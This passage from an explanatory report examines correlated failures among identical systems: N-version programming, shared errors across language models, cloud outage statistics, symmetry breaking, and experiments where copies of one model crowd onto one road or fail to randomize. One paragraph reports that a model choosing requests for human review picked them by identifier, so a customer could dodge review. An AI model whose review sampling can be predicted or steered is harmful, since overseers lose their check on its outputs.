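Voting cut the average number of failures to about a third. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures, but the rest averaged about 416 each, slightly more than a single program. One would expect this pattern if a minority of the programs shared a mistake. When a group includes one of those programs, the other two outvote it, but a group with two of them gains almost nothing from voting.

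Changing the programming language made little difference. The Shape of Code counts 424 to 426 inputs with multiple failures within each of the three languages and 429 across all of them, so the inputs must be almost the same for each language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, though Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification in their study. If the specification is the source, clarifying it may help more than using another language or model.

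Choosing models from different companies may not provide much diversity either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors if they come from the same company, have the same basic design or are similar in size. More accurate models also share more errors, even after accounting for these factors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and the errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of this correlation comes from the questions. If two sensible forecasters each give an event an 80 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, they make the same error without sharing any flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly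 models behave and whether they fail together, because the number of companies may overstate their diversity.

### One repair for every copy

Uniformity also makes repairs easier. Engineers who find a defect in one copy know that it is in all the others, and a single correction fixes the whole fleet. Google turned off its faulty code worldwide with one switch. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs contained 45 faults, and someone had to find and correct them program by program. Diversity therefore adds maintenance costs as well as development costs, because each version needs its own maintenance. Knight and Leveson noted that hardly anyone had tested whether spending the same money on checking one program thoroughly would achieve more.

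Copies disabled by a defect may be unable to receive a repair, as CrowdStrike's customers discovered. A channel that can deliver a repair everywhere within minutes can spread a new defect just as fast. Operators can reduce this risk by releasing new changes in stages and reserving the fast channel for undoing them. AT&T's engineers restored the old program, which had already carried the network's traffic, and looked for the flaw afterwards.

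## How often do cloud outages come from interactions between components?

The outages described so far are well known because they were unusually large or instructive, so they can't show how common such failures are. Several research groups have counted the causes of cloud incidents more systematically. All of them attribute only a minority of incidents to interaction between components, but they define interaction differently and use different records. The main counts date from 2016 to 2023.

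### Overloads that outlast their cause

Bronson and colleagues described metastable failures in 2021 and said the pattern was common, but gave no figures. Huang and colleagues then searched more than 600 public incident reports for signs of these failures, including recoveries that required operators to cut the load. They found 21 cases, with four each at AWS, Google and Microsoft Azure, and nine elsewhere.

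That is less than 3.5 per cent of the reports, but the share was much higher among the worst outages. Huang and colleagues classed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over about a decade as metastable, or 27 per cent. Reclassifying one outage would change that share by almost seven percentage points. AWS has published three more outage summaries since then. If the October 2025 outage counts as metastable because its lease system collapsed, the share is at least 5 of 18, or 28 per cent.

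These failures usually last for hours. Huang and colleagues list a duration for 18 of the 21 cases, and the most common range was four to ten hours. They report that 35 per cent of cases fell in this range, but their table shows 7 of 18, or 39 per cent. The median works out at about five and a half hours, and the longest outage, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

Engineers' errors triggered about 45 per cent of the failures. These errors included faulty configuration changes and code releases, and old defects that nobody had noticed. Load spikes triggered about 35 per cent, and about 45 per cent had more than one trigger. Retries kept more than half of the failures going.

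The count of 21 could be too low, because public reports are often incomplete and the search probably missed some cases. It could also be too high, because Huang and colleagues marked some of the 21 as only plausible and included the lightly loaded database cluster that recovered by itself, which was not a metastable failure by their definition.

In an earlier study, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched the web month by month for outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 popular services, including Gmail and Netflix. They found 597 unplanned outages, but public reports gave a cause for only 242. Excess load of any kind contributed to 31 of these, or 13 per cent. The paper gives 9 per cent because it divides by the number of cause labels, and one outage could have several.

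Some of the overloads happened on busy days such as New Year's Eve, when more customers arrived than a service could handle. Others were recovery storms, in which an automatic repair creates so much traffic that it causes more failures. At Facebook in September 2010, every client misread a valid configuration change as an error. Their automatic recovery overwhelmed the database with queries, and the clients kept retrying. This was a coordination failure among machines that followed the same rule, while a New Year's Eve rush may just be a shortage of capacity. Gunawi and colleagues don't report how many of the 31 outages were of each kind.

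### Failures between different services

A service can also fail because another service has failed. Gunawi and colleagues found this in 28 of the 242 outages (12 per cent) with a known cause. That count includes problems at internet providers, such as a cut cable.

The share was somewhat higher at Microsoft Teams. Satarin's (2023) slides on *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty, Bansal and Nath, list the causes of 152 serious incidents there. Failures of services that Teams depended on caused 16 per cent, second only to code bugs, at 27 per cent. Both kinds took significantly longer to detect than the rest.

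*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) counted an incident only if each system worked according to its own specification but the systems were built on conflicting assumptions. It excluded competition for the same hardware and dependency failures. A dependency failure can happen even when two services interact correctly, just as a power cut can close a shop that uses electricity properly.

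The sample consisted of all 15 AWS summaries then available and 20 recent reports each from Google Cloud and Azure. Eleven of the 55 incidents (20 per cent) met the definition. The median duration was 106 minutes, and eight of the eleven disrupted other services. In one, a deregistered monitor reported zero resource use for Google's User-ID system. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut User-ID's resources, which also disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

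Tang and colleagues also collected 120 such failures from the bug reports of seven open-source programs. One resembles the failure of the supermarket tills that retried too soon. Flink, which processes data, requested capacity from YARN, which allocates computing resources, and repeated the request every half second. Flink's programmers had assumed YARN would always respond within that time, but it took longer when Flink needed a lot of capacity. Flink then requested everything still outstanding again, plus more, and the thousands of requests overloaded YARN.

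The paper also gives a figure of 37 per cent for open-source software. This appears to refer to 39 of 105 bug reports that the compilers of an older collection had already marked as possibly involving several systems, so it is not a share of all failures.

### Data formats and timing

Some interaction failures are recorded as ordinary software bugs. The blog post *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019) summarises a paper of the same name by Liu, Lu and colleagues, who studied 112 serious Azure incidents caused by software bugs in 2018. Such bugs caused about 40 per cent of Azure's serious incidents in that period.

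Conflicting assumptions about data formats caused 21 per cent of the 112 incidents, and all but one of these involved more than one process or machine. For example, a service that used to return an empty list when it found nothing might return an error after an update, which breaks any program that still expects the list. Timing bugs caused another 13 per cent, and many were races in which several machines changed the same stored data, as in the DynamoDB outage of 2025.

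Data-format and timing bugs together account for about 14 per cent of all serious incidents at Azure, if no bug belongs to both groups. The share could be higher at other companies, because Microsoft used model checking and other tools that find many concurrency bugs before release.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The table converts the main results into shares of incidents.

| Study | Incidents | What the researchers counted | Share |
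|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | More than 600 public reports | Metastable failures | Less than 3.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 15 major AWS outages | Metastable failures | 27% |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 242 public outages with a known cause | Excess load | 13% |
| Gunawi and colleagues | The same 242 outages | Failures of other services | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues | About 280 serious Azure incidents | Data-format bugs | About 8% |
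| Liu and colleagues | The same 280 incidents | Timing bugs | About 5% |
| *How to Fight Production Incidents?* | 152 serious Microsoft Teams incidents | Failures of services that Teams depends on | 16% |
| Tang and colleagues | 55 public reports from three companies | Conflicting assumptions between systems | 20% |

Adding or averaging these figures would be a mistake. Two of the studies apparently used the same 15 AWS outages, so one outage could appear in both counts. The studies also define interaction differently. Gunawi and colleagues count a provider's cut cable as a cross-service failure, while Tang and colleagues would exclude it. The names for similar problems vary too. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) look for "self-sustaining cascading failures", in which a fault spreads between components and reproduces itself. Many metastable failures fit that description.

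Public reports over-represent large outages. AWS promises a summary only for events that affect customers broadly and significantly, such as when a large share of requests to a control plane fail. A retry storm that ends after two minutes would probably not be counted. News coverage similarly over-represents outages at popular services.

A company's internal records can include smaller incidents, but they reflect one company's software and habits. Eldenk and Çetin (2025), in *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition*, for example, analysed 107 incidents at Carbon Health, a healthcare company that was dividing its software into smaller services. Internal records also have gaps, and the Teams researchers dropped about 35 per cent of incidents because nobody had written a complete analysis of them. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation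 like those that public agencies carry out for cars.

Another difficulty is that one outage can have several causes. In 2014, an Azure operator mistakenly applied a configuration change to the entire infrastructure during an upgrade, which exposed a bug. Gunawi and colleagues gave this outage four labels, one each for the upgrade, configuration, human error and bug. The Teams researchers gave each incident only one label. *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single label can't capture everything that contributed to an incident, and shows that different teams choose their labels from different lists.

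Studies can undercount metastable failures when they classify outages by trigger. *Incidents*, a review of several hundred cases from 2018, classified each case by its trigger instead of its root cause. If a bad configuration change starts an outage and retries prolong it for eight hours, this method counts the whole outage as a configuration problem. Engineers' errors triggered almost half of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues found, so other studies may have classified many coordination failures as "configuration" or "bugs".

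The number of incidents depends on whether related ones are counted together or separately. Ghosh, Grover and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems*, describe how one failure can set off several incidents in dependent services, which engineers often examine separately. Linking them afterwards can be difficult because cause and effect can be hard to separate in a cascading failure, as Surfing Complexity (2026) notes in discussing an outage at the social network Bluesky.

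### From different services to identical copies

Many failures between services occur because the services are different. Copies of one program use the same data formats and interpret settings in the same way, so they should avoid most of these mismatches. The main exception is during an upgrade, when old and new versions run side by side. So much of Tang and colleagues' 20 per cent and most of Azure's data-format bugs would not carry over to a fleet of copies. Overloads and races would still carry over, because they can occur between identical programs.

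Copies are also more exposed to common-mode failures, which Gunawi and colleagues describe but do not count. In one outage, several data servers leaked memory because they had trouble communicating with the same dead server. In another, the main and backup network devices had the same memory error. Huang and colleagues' table doesn't show whether the clients that kept retrying were copies of one program.

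The share of outages that come from interactions is also weak evidence of how often a fleet fails. Almost half of the services in Gunawi and colleagues' sample averaged at least three reported outages a year. If a service had three outages a year and a quarter of them came from interactions, it would average less than one interaction outage a year. A service with thirty outages a year and the same share would have ten times as many.

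The evidence suggests that interactions between components cause between a few per cent and roughly a quarter of serious incidents at large cloud services. The low end covers only metastable failures, and the high end comes from the largest outages at a single company. None of these studies measured how often copies of one program cause an outage by interfering with one another.

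## Can identical agents choose to do different things?

Identical agents can act differently if something outside their shared program differs, such as their names, random numbers or start times. If nothing differs and the program is deterministic, they always make the same choice, however intelligent they are. Whether this causes problems depends on the task.

In a matching task, agents succeed by choosing the same thing. Two copies working on one report, for example, have to save it under the same file name. In a dividing task, they succeed by choosing different things. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots between two charging bays, each with room for one. If both robots go left, one can't charge. Copies should find matching easier than a mixed group would, and dividing harder. Many jobs involve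 both, because a team may have to agree on one plan and then divide up its parts.

### Matching without communication

Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they choose the same one. If they chose at random, they would win one time in a hundred. People often do better because many of them choose a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point.

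*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Its score is the number of options times the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. With five options, the score is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and 5 if everyone agrees.

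When asked to coordinate on the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, a group of Llama models scored 2.24 and a group of Qwen models scored 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, the scores were 2.18, 2.50 and 2.14. Models from one family matched better than models from different families. People clearly did better than a mixed group of models on the Nottingham questions. Each family contained several versions of a model, so exact copies might match better still.

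The models often found different options salient than people did. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess another player's choice mostly picked 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. The experimenters shuffled the options between runs, so two models that both chose the first option could give different answers. Copies that all received the options in the same order could match every time by choosing the first.

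Longer reasoning did not improve the scores. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate explanation and then chose the first option anyway. Telling the models to answer like a person from the city in question raised their scores to or above the human level.

The study also includes a game in which two players must agree on how to divide several discs on a board. The players sit on different squares, and each separately assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. A GPT-oss model and recorded human partners together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. When one player simply assigned each disc to the closer player, the pair earned about 66. That rule works because the players sit on different squares; if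 they shared one, every disc would be equally close to both.

### Why identical agents cannot divide a task

A deterministic program always takes the same next step from the same memory and input. If both charging robots run the same deterministic program and receive the same information, then when one goes left, so does the other. Talking doesn't help, because both robots announce that they will go left, receive the same message, and respond to it in the same way, perhaps by switching to the right. Predicting what the other robot will do doesn't help either, because both reach the same conclusion.

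In *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, Angluin (1980) proved a general result of this kind for anonymous networks, in which the computers run the same program and have no names. The standard task is leader election, in which exactly one computer must become the leader and organise the others. No deterministic program can do this if the network is too symmetric.

Suppose identical computers are arranged in a ring, each linked to one neighbour on either side, and all start in the same state. In the first step they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages and move to the same new state. The same happens in every later step. If one computer ever declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same step. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) puts this in the first person: "as soon as I stick my hand up", so does everyone in an equivalent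 position.

Other networks are less symmetric. In a star, the central computer has more links than the rest, so the program can make it the leader. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) mentions a network of two groups, in which each computer has a link to every member of the other group. These computers can elect a leader only if the sizes of the groups have no common factor, so groups of two and three can do it but groups of two and four cannot. According to *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (2021), some networks were too symmetric to elect a leader even in Angluin's own model, which let two neighbours take different roles when they interacted.

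Something similar may happen on real roads. Qi and colleagues cite reports that several self-driving cars from one company blocked one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. One car has to wait while the other passes, and they argue that cars with identical strategies could not take these different roles. This explanation is their interpretation of the reports, not a finding from an investigation of the cars' software.

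### Choosing at random

Identical agents in identical situations can act differently if they choose at random. This is one form of symmetry breaking, the general term for any means by which such agents come to act differently. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained teams to play a game that two players win only if they choose different actions. All members of a team used the same learned program. With six existing training methods, the teams never won when each player took the action the program rated highest, but they won half the time when the players chose at random according to the program's probabilities.

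In a larger version, *n* agents choose among *n* tasks, and the goal is for each agent to choose a different one. Of the *n*ⁿ possible combinations of choices, *n*! give each agent its own task, so the chance of complete success is *n*!/*n*ⁿ. This is 1/2 for two agents but only 24/256, or about 9 per cent, for four.

An operator may care more about how many tasks get done than about avoiding every duplicate. If *n* agents each choose one of *n* tasks independently at random, each agent misses a particular task with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so they all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent in a large group. The agents therefore cover about 63 per cent of the tasks on average. If they all make the same choice, they cover only one task, regardless of the group's size.

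| Agents and tasks | Chance that all agents choose differently | Average share of tasks covered by random choice | Share covered by identical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% | 33% |
| 4 | 9% | 68% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 65% | 10% |
| 1,200 | Practically zero | 63% | 0.08% |

At the first attempt, 1,200 agents choosing at random would cover about 759 tasks. Suppose the agents can then see which tasks are still free, and one agent keeps each task that several have chosen. If the others choose again among the free tasks, only about 22 tasks are still free after four rounds. Jitter works on the same principle, except that clients divide up moments instead of tasks.

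Random choice can't guarantee success by a deadline, as *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* explains. If a random procedure always elected a leader within ten steps, it would have to succeed even when every agent's coin landed the same way each time. But those agents would behave exactly like identical deterministic ones, which can't elect a leader in a symmetric network, so a small chance of failure always remains.

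Agents that can communicate do much better if they share their random numbers before they act. Each agent draws a number and announces it. The agent with the highest number takes the first task, the next highest takes the second, and so on. This fails only if two agents draw the same number. If four agents draw from four possible numbers, their numbers all differ 9 per cent of the time, which is no better than choosing tasks at random. With 256 possible numbers, they all differ about 98 per cent of the time, and with 65,536, about 99.99 per cent.

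Patil and colleagues offer a proof that identical players can't beat this method's chance of success for a given amount of shared randomness. The proof assumes that a tie always leads to failure, which is true only if the players draw no further random numbers. Two players with the same number could still toss private coins and sometimes choose differently.

The researchers built the method into a learned program. At every step, each agent draws a random number, shares it and ignores agents with lower numbers. Teams trained this way won every two-player and three-player game of the kind they had practised, but training failed with five players. In a combat game based on StarCraft, teams trained on one battle won 49.7 per cent of larger battles they had never practised. They won none when the researchers removed this ranking or replaced it with unstructured noise. However, the ranking reduced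 their success in the original battle from 100 to 83 per cent.

In a food-collecting game, the agents did about as well without the ranking. Food kept appearing in random places, so agents in different positions had different things to do. A shared program needs its own source of randomness only when nothing else distinguishes the agents.

### What each remedy needs

The simplest remedy is to give each agent a different number and a common rule, such as "agent 3 takes task 3". This covers every task at once, without messages or randomness. But someone has to assign the numbers, keep them unique, and keep the list of agents up to date. If agent 3 crashes, nobody does task 3 until another agent or an operator notices. A company that starts all the copies itself can usually manage the numbering, but two cars that meet by chance on a narrow road may have no common list.

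| Remedy | How the agents divide the work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct numbers and an agreed rule | Agent 3 takes task 3 | Someone to assign the numbers and replace missing agents |
| Private random choice | Each agent picks a task at random | A separate source of randomness for each agent, and tolerance for gaps and duplicates |
| Shared random numbers | Agents rank themselves by number | Communication and a common ranking rule |
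| Different starting times | The first agent to start takes the first role | Starts that really differ, and a way to detect who is already active |
| Taking turns | Each agent chooses after seeing earlier choices | An agreed order and time for every turn |
| Different surroundings | Each agent takes the nearest task | Agents in different places that know one another's positions |
| Reacting to one another | Agents adjust until their roles are clear | Time, and a clear view of the others' behaviour |

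Different starting times can be enough to make otherwise identical agents act differently. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (Miller, Pelc and Yadav, 2020) studies radio devices that have no names and all run the same deterministic program. These devices can elect a leader only if they wake up at different times, and only some patterns of waking times work. An operator who starts a thousand copies at the same instant removes this source of difference.

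Identical agents can find it hard to arrange turns. Patil and colleagues point out that the agents first have to agree on who goes first, which itself requires them to choose differently. Qi and colleagues warn of a similar problem with fixed priorities, where two agents with the same strategy may each claim priority over the other.

Their own method leaves both arrangements open until the agents meet. Each agent then uses the other's movements to estimate which arrangement the other is leaning towards, and adjusts its own plan. In a simulation of two aircraft that had to swap places, a small difference grew until both settled on a direction, sometimes clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise. Something, such as sensor noise, still has to create the initial difference. The adjustment also takes time, which a fleet whose machines all react within a second may not have.

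### Do language models use these remedies?

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same prompt can therefore give different answers, but they rarely do if one answer has nearly all the probability.

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how well copies divide themselves in practice. Each agent's prompt described it as a member of a group whose members had to choose, without communicating, whether to participate. The group's goal was to keep the participating share, *f*, close to one third by minimising the loss (*f* − 1/3)². The prompt did not give the group's size or ask for a random choice. Each group was four separate calls to the same model.

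Four agents can't have exactly one third of their number participate. The loss is lowest, at about 0.007, when one agent participates, but this requires agreed roles. If each agent participates independently with a probability of one third, the average loss is 0.056. If nobody participates, the loss is 0.111.

Most prompts included an identifier, a long string of digits and letters like those that label database records. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly fitted a simple rule that the prompts did not contain: read the identifier as a number and participate if it lies in the lowest third of the possible range. Other models seemed to check whether the number was divisible by three. When the researchers switched off reasoning, the three models they could test this way followed neither rule.

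Using the identifier this way is like drawing a random number, and it works if each agent has its own random identifier. The researchers varied what group members could see and ran 64 groups per model in each condition. The table gives GPT-6 Sol's result first, then Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

| What the four agents received | Agents that participated | Groups in which all chose the same | Average loss |
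|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 24% / 0% | 39% / 100% | 0.067 / 0.111 |
| A private random identifier each | 36% / 30% | 13% / 20% | 0.041 / 0.047 |
| A private random number each | 33% / 33% | 20% / 20% | 0.051 / 0.051 |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | 57% / 22% | 0% / 31% | 0.075 / 0.043 |
| One shared random identifier | 36% / 32% | 91% / 88% | 0.211 / 0.192 |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 95% / 93% | 78% / 73% | 0.385 / 0.368 |

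With a shared identifier, all four agents made the same choice in 91 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups. Independent choices at the same rates would have produced unanimity in only 19 and 22 per cent. About a third of the agents participated overall, so an operator who checked only the average participation rate would see nothing wrong. If all four always act together and participate a third of the time, the average loss is 0.222, close to what the researchers measured. The groups would have done better if nobody had ever participated.

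Identifiers created in the same millisecond caused a different problem. This common type of identifier begins with its creation time, and only the later digits are random. In September 2026, they all fell about 1/157 of the way through the possible range, well within the lowest third. Almost every agent therefore participated under the rule, even though their identifiers were different.

Identical prompts alone did not explain the unanimity. Without an identifier, 39 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Gemini never participated without one. Summaries of its reasoning in an earlier test often included the argument that identical agents would all choose alike, so it was safer for none of them to take part. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, followed the identifier less closely, and 33 per cent of its groups with a shared identifier were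 unanimous.

Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 could have solved the problem, because a rule such as "participate if your number is divisible by three" would have selected exactly one agent. Summaries of GPT-6 Sol's reasoning usually mentioned remainders or divisibility, but agent 1 participated in 92 per cent of groups, agent 2 in 2 per cent, agent 3 in all of them and agent 4 in 34 per cent. No single remainder rule gives this pattern. The copies had no agreed rule and no assurance that each number belonged to only one agent.

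### Telling agents to be random

The prompt may not have made clear that the agents should choose independently, so Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. This helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69 per cent of the Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18 and 40 per cent expected by chance. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol chose to participate in only 3 per cent of its answers and Gemini in none.

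When the researchers renamed a shared identifier from an agent's ID to a record's ID, the share of unanimous GPT-6 Sol groups fell to 59 per cent and Gemini mostly stopped participating. When each agent received both a shared record ID and its own agent ID, both models' answers mostly followed the agent ID, and the loss stayed near the level for private identifiers. Giving each copy its own random ID therefore worked better than telling it to be random.

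Mixing models might not help much. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with the 53 per cent expected if they chose independently. However, the researchers did not test mixed groups. They also tested each condition in a single run, mostly with one wording of the prompt, and 21 of the 89 predictions they had fixed in advance failed. The exact percentages may therefore change with the prompt or model version.

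In another experiment, four models received customer requests one at a time and were explicitly asked to send about 1 per cent of them, chosen at random, to a human for review. In one test GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 requests, all of them among the 18 whose identifiers lay in the lowest 1 per cent of the range. A customer who knew this rule and could choose an identifier would be able to avoid review. When the models were told not to base their choice on any part of the request, none of the four selected any of its 96 requests.

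The models did much better when the researchers included a fresh random number with each request. Even without instructions on how to use it, all four models followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers called for a review, so the test gives limited evidence about rare events. In the group task, all three models tested participated exactly when their private number was below one third, in all 768 answers. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random number in ordinary trusted software and giving the model a new one for each decision.

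## What happens when copies of one language model share a limited resource?

In several experiments in 2026, copies of one language model crowded onto one part of a shared resource and left the rest nearly idle. The experiments used congestion games, in which an option becomes worse as more players choose it. The agents have to divide themselves between the options, as in the charging-bay example, and also get the proportions right.

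The best-known congestion game is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. It is named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursdays (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, 2025). In the game, people enjoy the evening only if fewer than about 60 per cent of them go. They decide separately, knowing how many went in earlier weeks. If everyone predicts a quiet evening, everyone goes, which makes the prediction wrong. When simulated players used different forecasting methods, attendance fluctuated around 60 per cent. If all the players in a simplified version used the same method, attendance would repeat in cycles or leave capacity unused, according to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026).

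### Fifty drivers and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave language models a similar problem. Each morning, *N* commuters choose between two identical roads. A road that carries *n* of them takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is 60 minutes with half the commuters and 100 with all of them. If a share *p* takes one of the roads, the average travel time is 60 + 160(*p* − 1/2)² minutes, so an even split gives the lowest average, 60 minutes. If 50 commuters each tossed a coin, chance imbalances would raise the average to 60.8 minutes.

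The main experiment had 50 agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off. The agents could not communicate. Each prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road choices and travel times from the past five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might respond. The researchers varied only the daily traffic broadcast and ran each version ten times, for 60 simulated days each time.

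| Broadcast | Average share on the busier road | Agents that changed roads each day | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 73% | 66% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 63% | About 70% | 64 minutes |
| The tip plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 97% | 7% | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, the crowd moved back and forth between the roads. In one run, 29 agents took the slower road on the second day. All 29 then switched, and 19 of the 21 on the other road stayed, so the split the next day was 48 to 2. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every morning. The agents knew only their own travel times, but a slow trip gave everyone on the crowded road the same reason to leave it.

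The tip worked well because only about half the agents followed it. When the tip came with a one-sentence warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested, almost all the agents avoided that road. It stayed nearly empty, so the next day's broadcast recommended it again, with the same warning.

Suppose 47 agents are on one road and three on the other. The 47 take 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes, the three take 24.8, and the average is about 91. If just one agent left the crowded road for the other, its trip would take 26.4 minutes, a saving of almost 69. Selfishness can't explain the jam, because an agent that cared only about its own time should have switched, which would also have helped the 46 it left behind. Yet none of the ten groups escaped the jam, even when the researchers continued the runs to day 100. In groups of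 20, the few agents that tried the empty road nearly always went back the next day.

In one run, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89 per cent of their stated reasons. These explanations may not show how the model made its choice, but they fit a simple account in which every copy expected the others to take the empty road and none considered that the others would expect the same.

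The agents responded to whatever message they received that morning. On day 31 of separate runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times. At least 96 per cent of the agents immediately chose the emptier road, which moved the jam there, and average times then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. When the researchers added travel times to the tip, the average was 80 minutes, longer than with the tip alone, because about 82 per cent of agents now followed the tip.

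Warning a quarter of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the other agents received travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. About 70 per cent of agents given travel times chose the emptier road, compared with only about 4 per cent of those given the warning. If 30 per cent receive the warning and the rest receive travel times, the expected share on that road is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 4, or about 50 per cent. The real groups split less evenly than this calculation predicts, but it accounts for the general pattern.

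### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues called a run frozen if one road stayed crowded and few agents changed roads. All ten main runs with the warning froze, but freezing depended heavily on the model. With the tip alone, only about a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents took the recommended road, and adding the warning cut this to 13 per cent for both. Their average times rose by only about three and five minutes, and none of their runs froze. Wording also mattered, as GPT-5.4 mini still froze with one rephrased warning, but another reduced the average time to 83 minutes.

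Under the warning, reasoning reduced GPT-5.4 mini's average travel time from 91.5 minutes, in the five runs used for comparison, to 70.0 with low reasoning effort and 74.7 with medium effort. No run with reasoning froze. Even with reasoning, the copies were still far from an even split, and the warning increased travel times.

GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, behaved differently and did not freeze when run without reasoning. At its default setting, which includes reasoning, it froze in all ten runs and averaged 92.4 minutes with the tip alone and 89.5 with the warning. In one run with only the tip, 88 per cent of its stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, so the warning was apparently not needed to prompt this reasoning.

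### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 simulated days, with a bonus for shorter trips. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when given travel times and 61.8 when given the tip and warning. Choosing by coin flip would average 62.0 minutes in a group of that size. GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions.

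Some of the people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and most kept their tendency throughout the session. These opposing habits could have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment did not test this directly. Under the warning, 98 of 100 GPT-5.4 mini agents took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 11 of 120 people.

Other research also finds that language models behave more uniformly than people. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) studies agents in a game about a shared resource and classifies 92 per cent of Claude agents, 95 per cent of Nova agents and all Llama agents as the same cooperative type. Studies of people regularly find a minority who take advantage of others' restraint. In one well-known experiment this minority was about 30 per cent, although the game was different.

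*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) measures how many steps ahead players reason about one another, and finds that identical agents cluster at one depth. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, widens the cluster but does not create the other kinds of player found among people. Combining agents with different settings brings the spread of depths much closer to the human one.

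Ezaki and colleagues then put GPT-5.4 mini agents and another 240 people on the same roads and gave them all the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones.

| Group of 20 | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
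| 15 agents, 5 people | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40. The groups came close to this split, because about 91 per cent of the time people took the road that the agents avoided. In the mixed groups, people changed roads after 73 per cent of slow days but only 22 per cent of fast ones, which is enough to find an empty road and stay on it without understanding the agents.

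The people partly corrected the agents' mistake and gained from it. Someone who sent an agent onto these roads would have done much worse than someone who chose their own road, a difference the group average doesn't show. The comparison between different mixes of people and agents is less reliable than one with fully random assignment, because the researchers filled the groups that needed more people first. The all-human and all-agent groups also played at different times, and the agents had no bonus to earn.

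### A server that recovered

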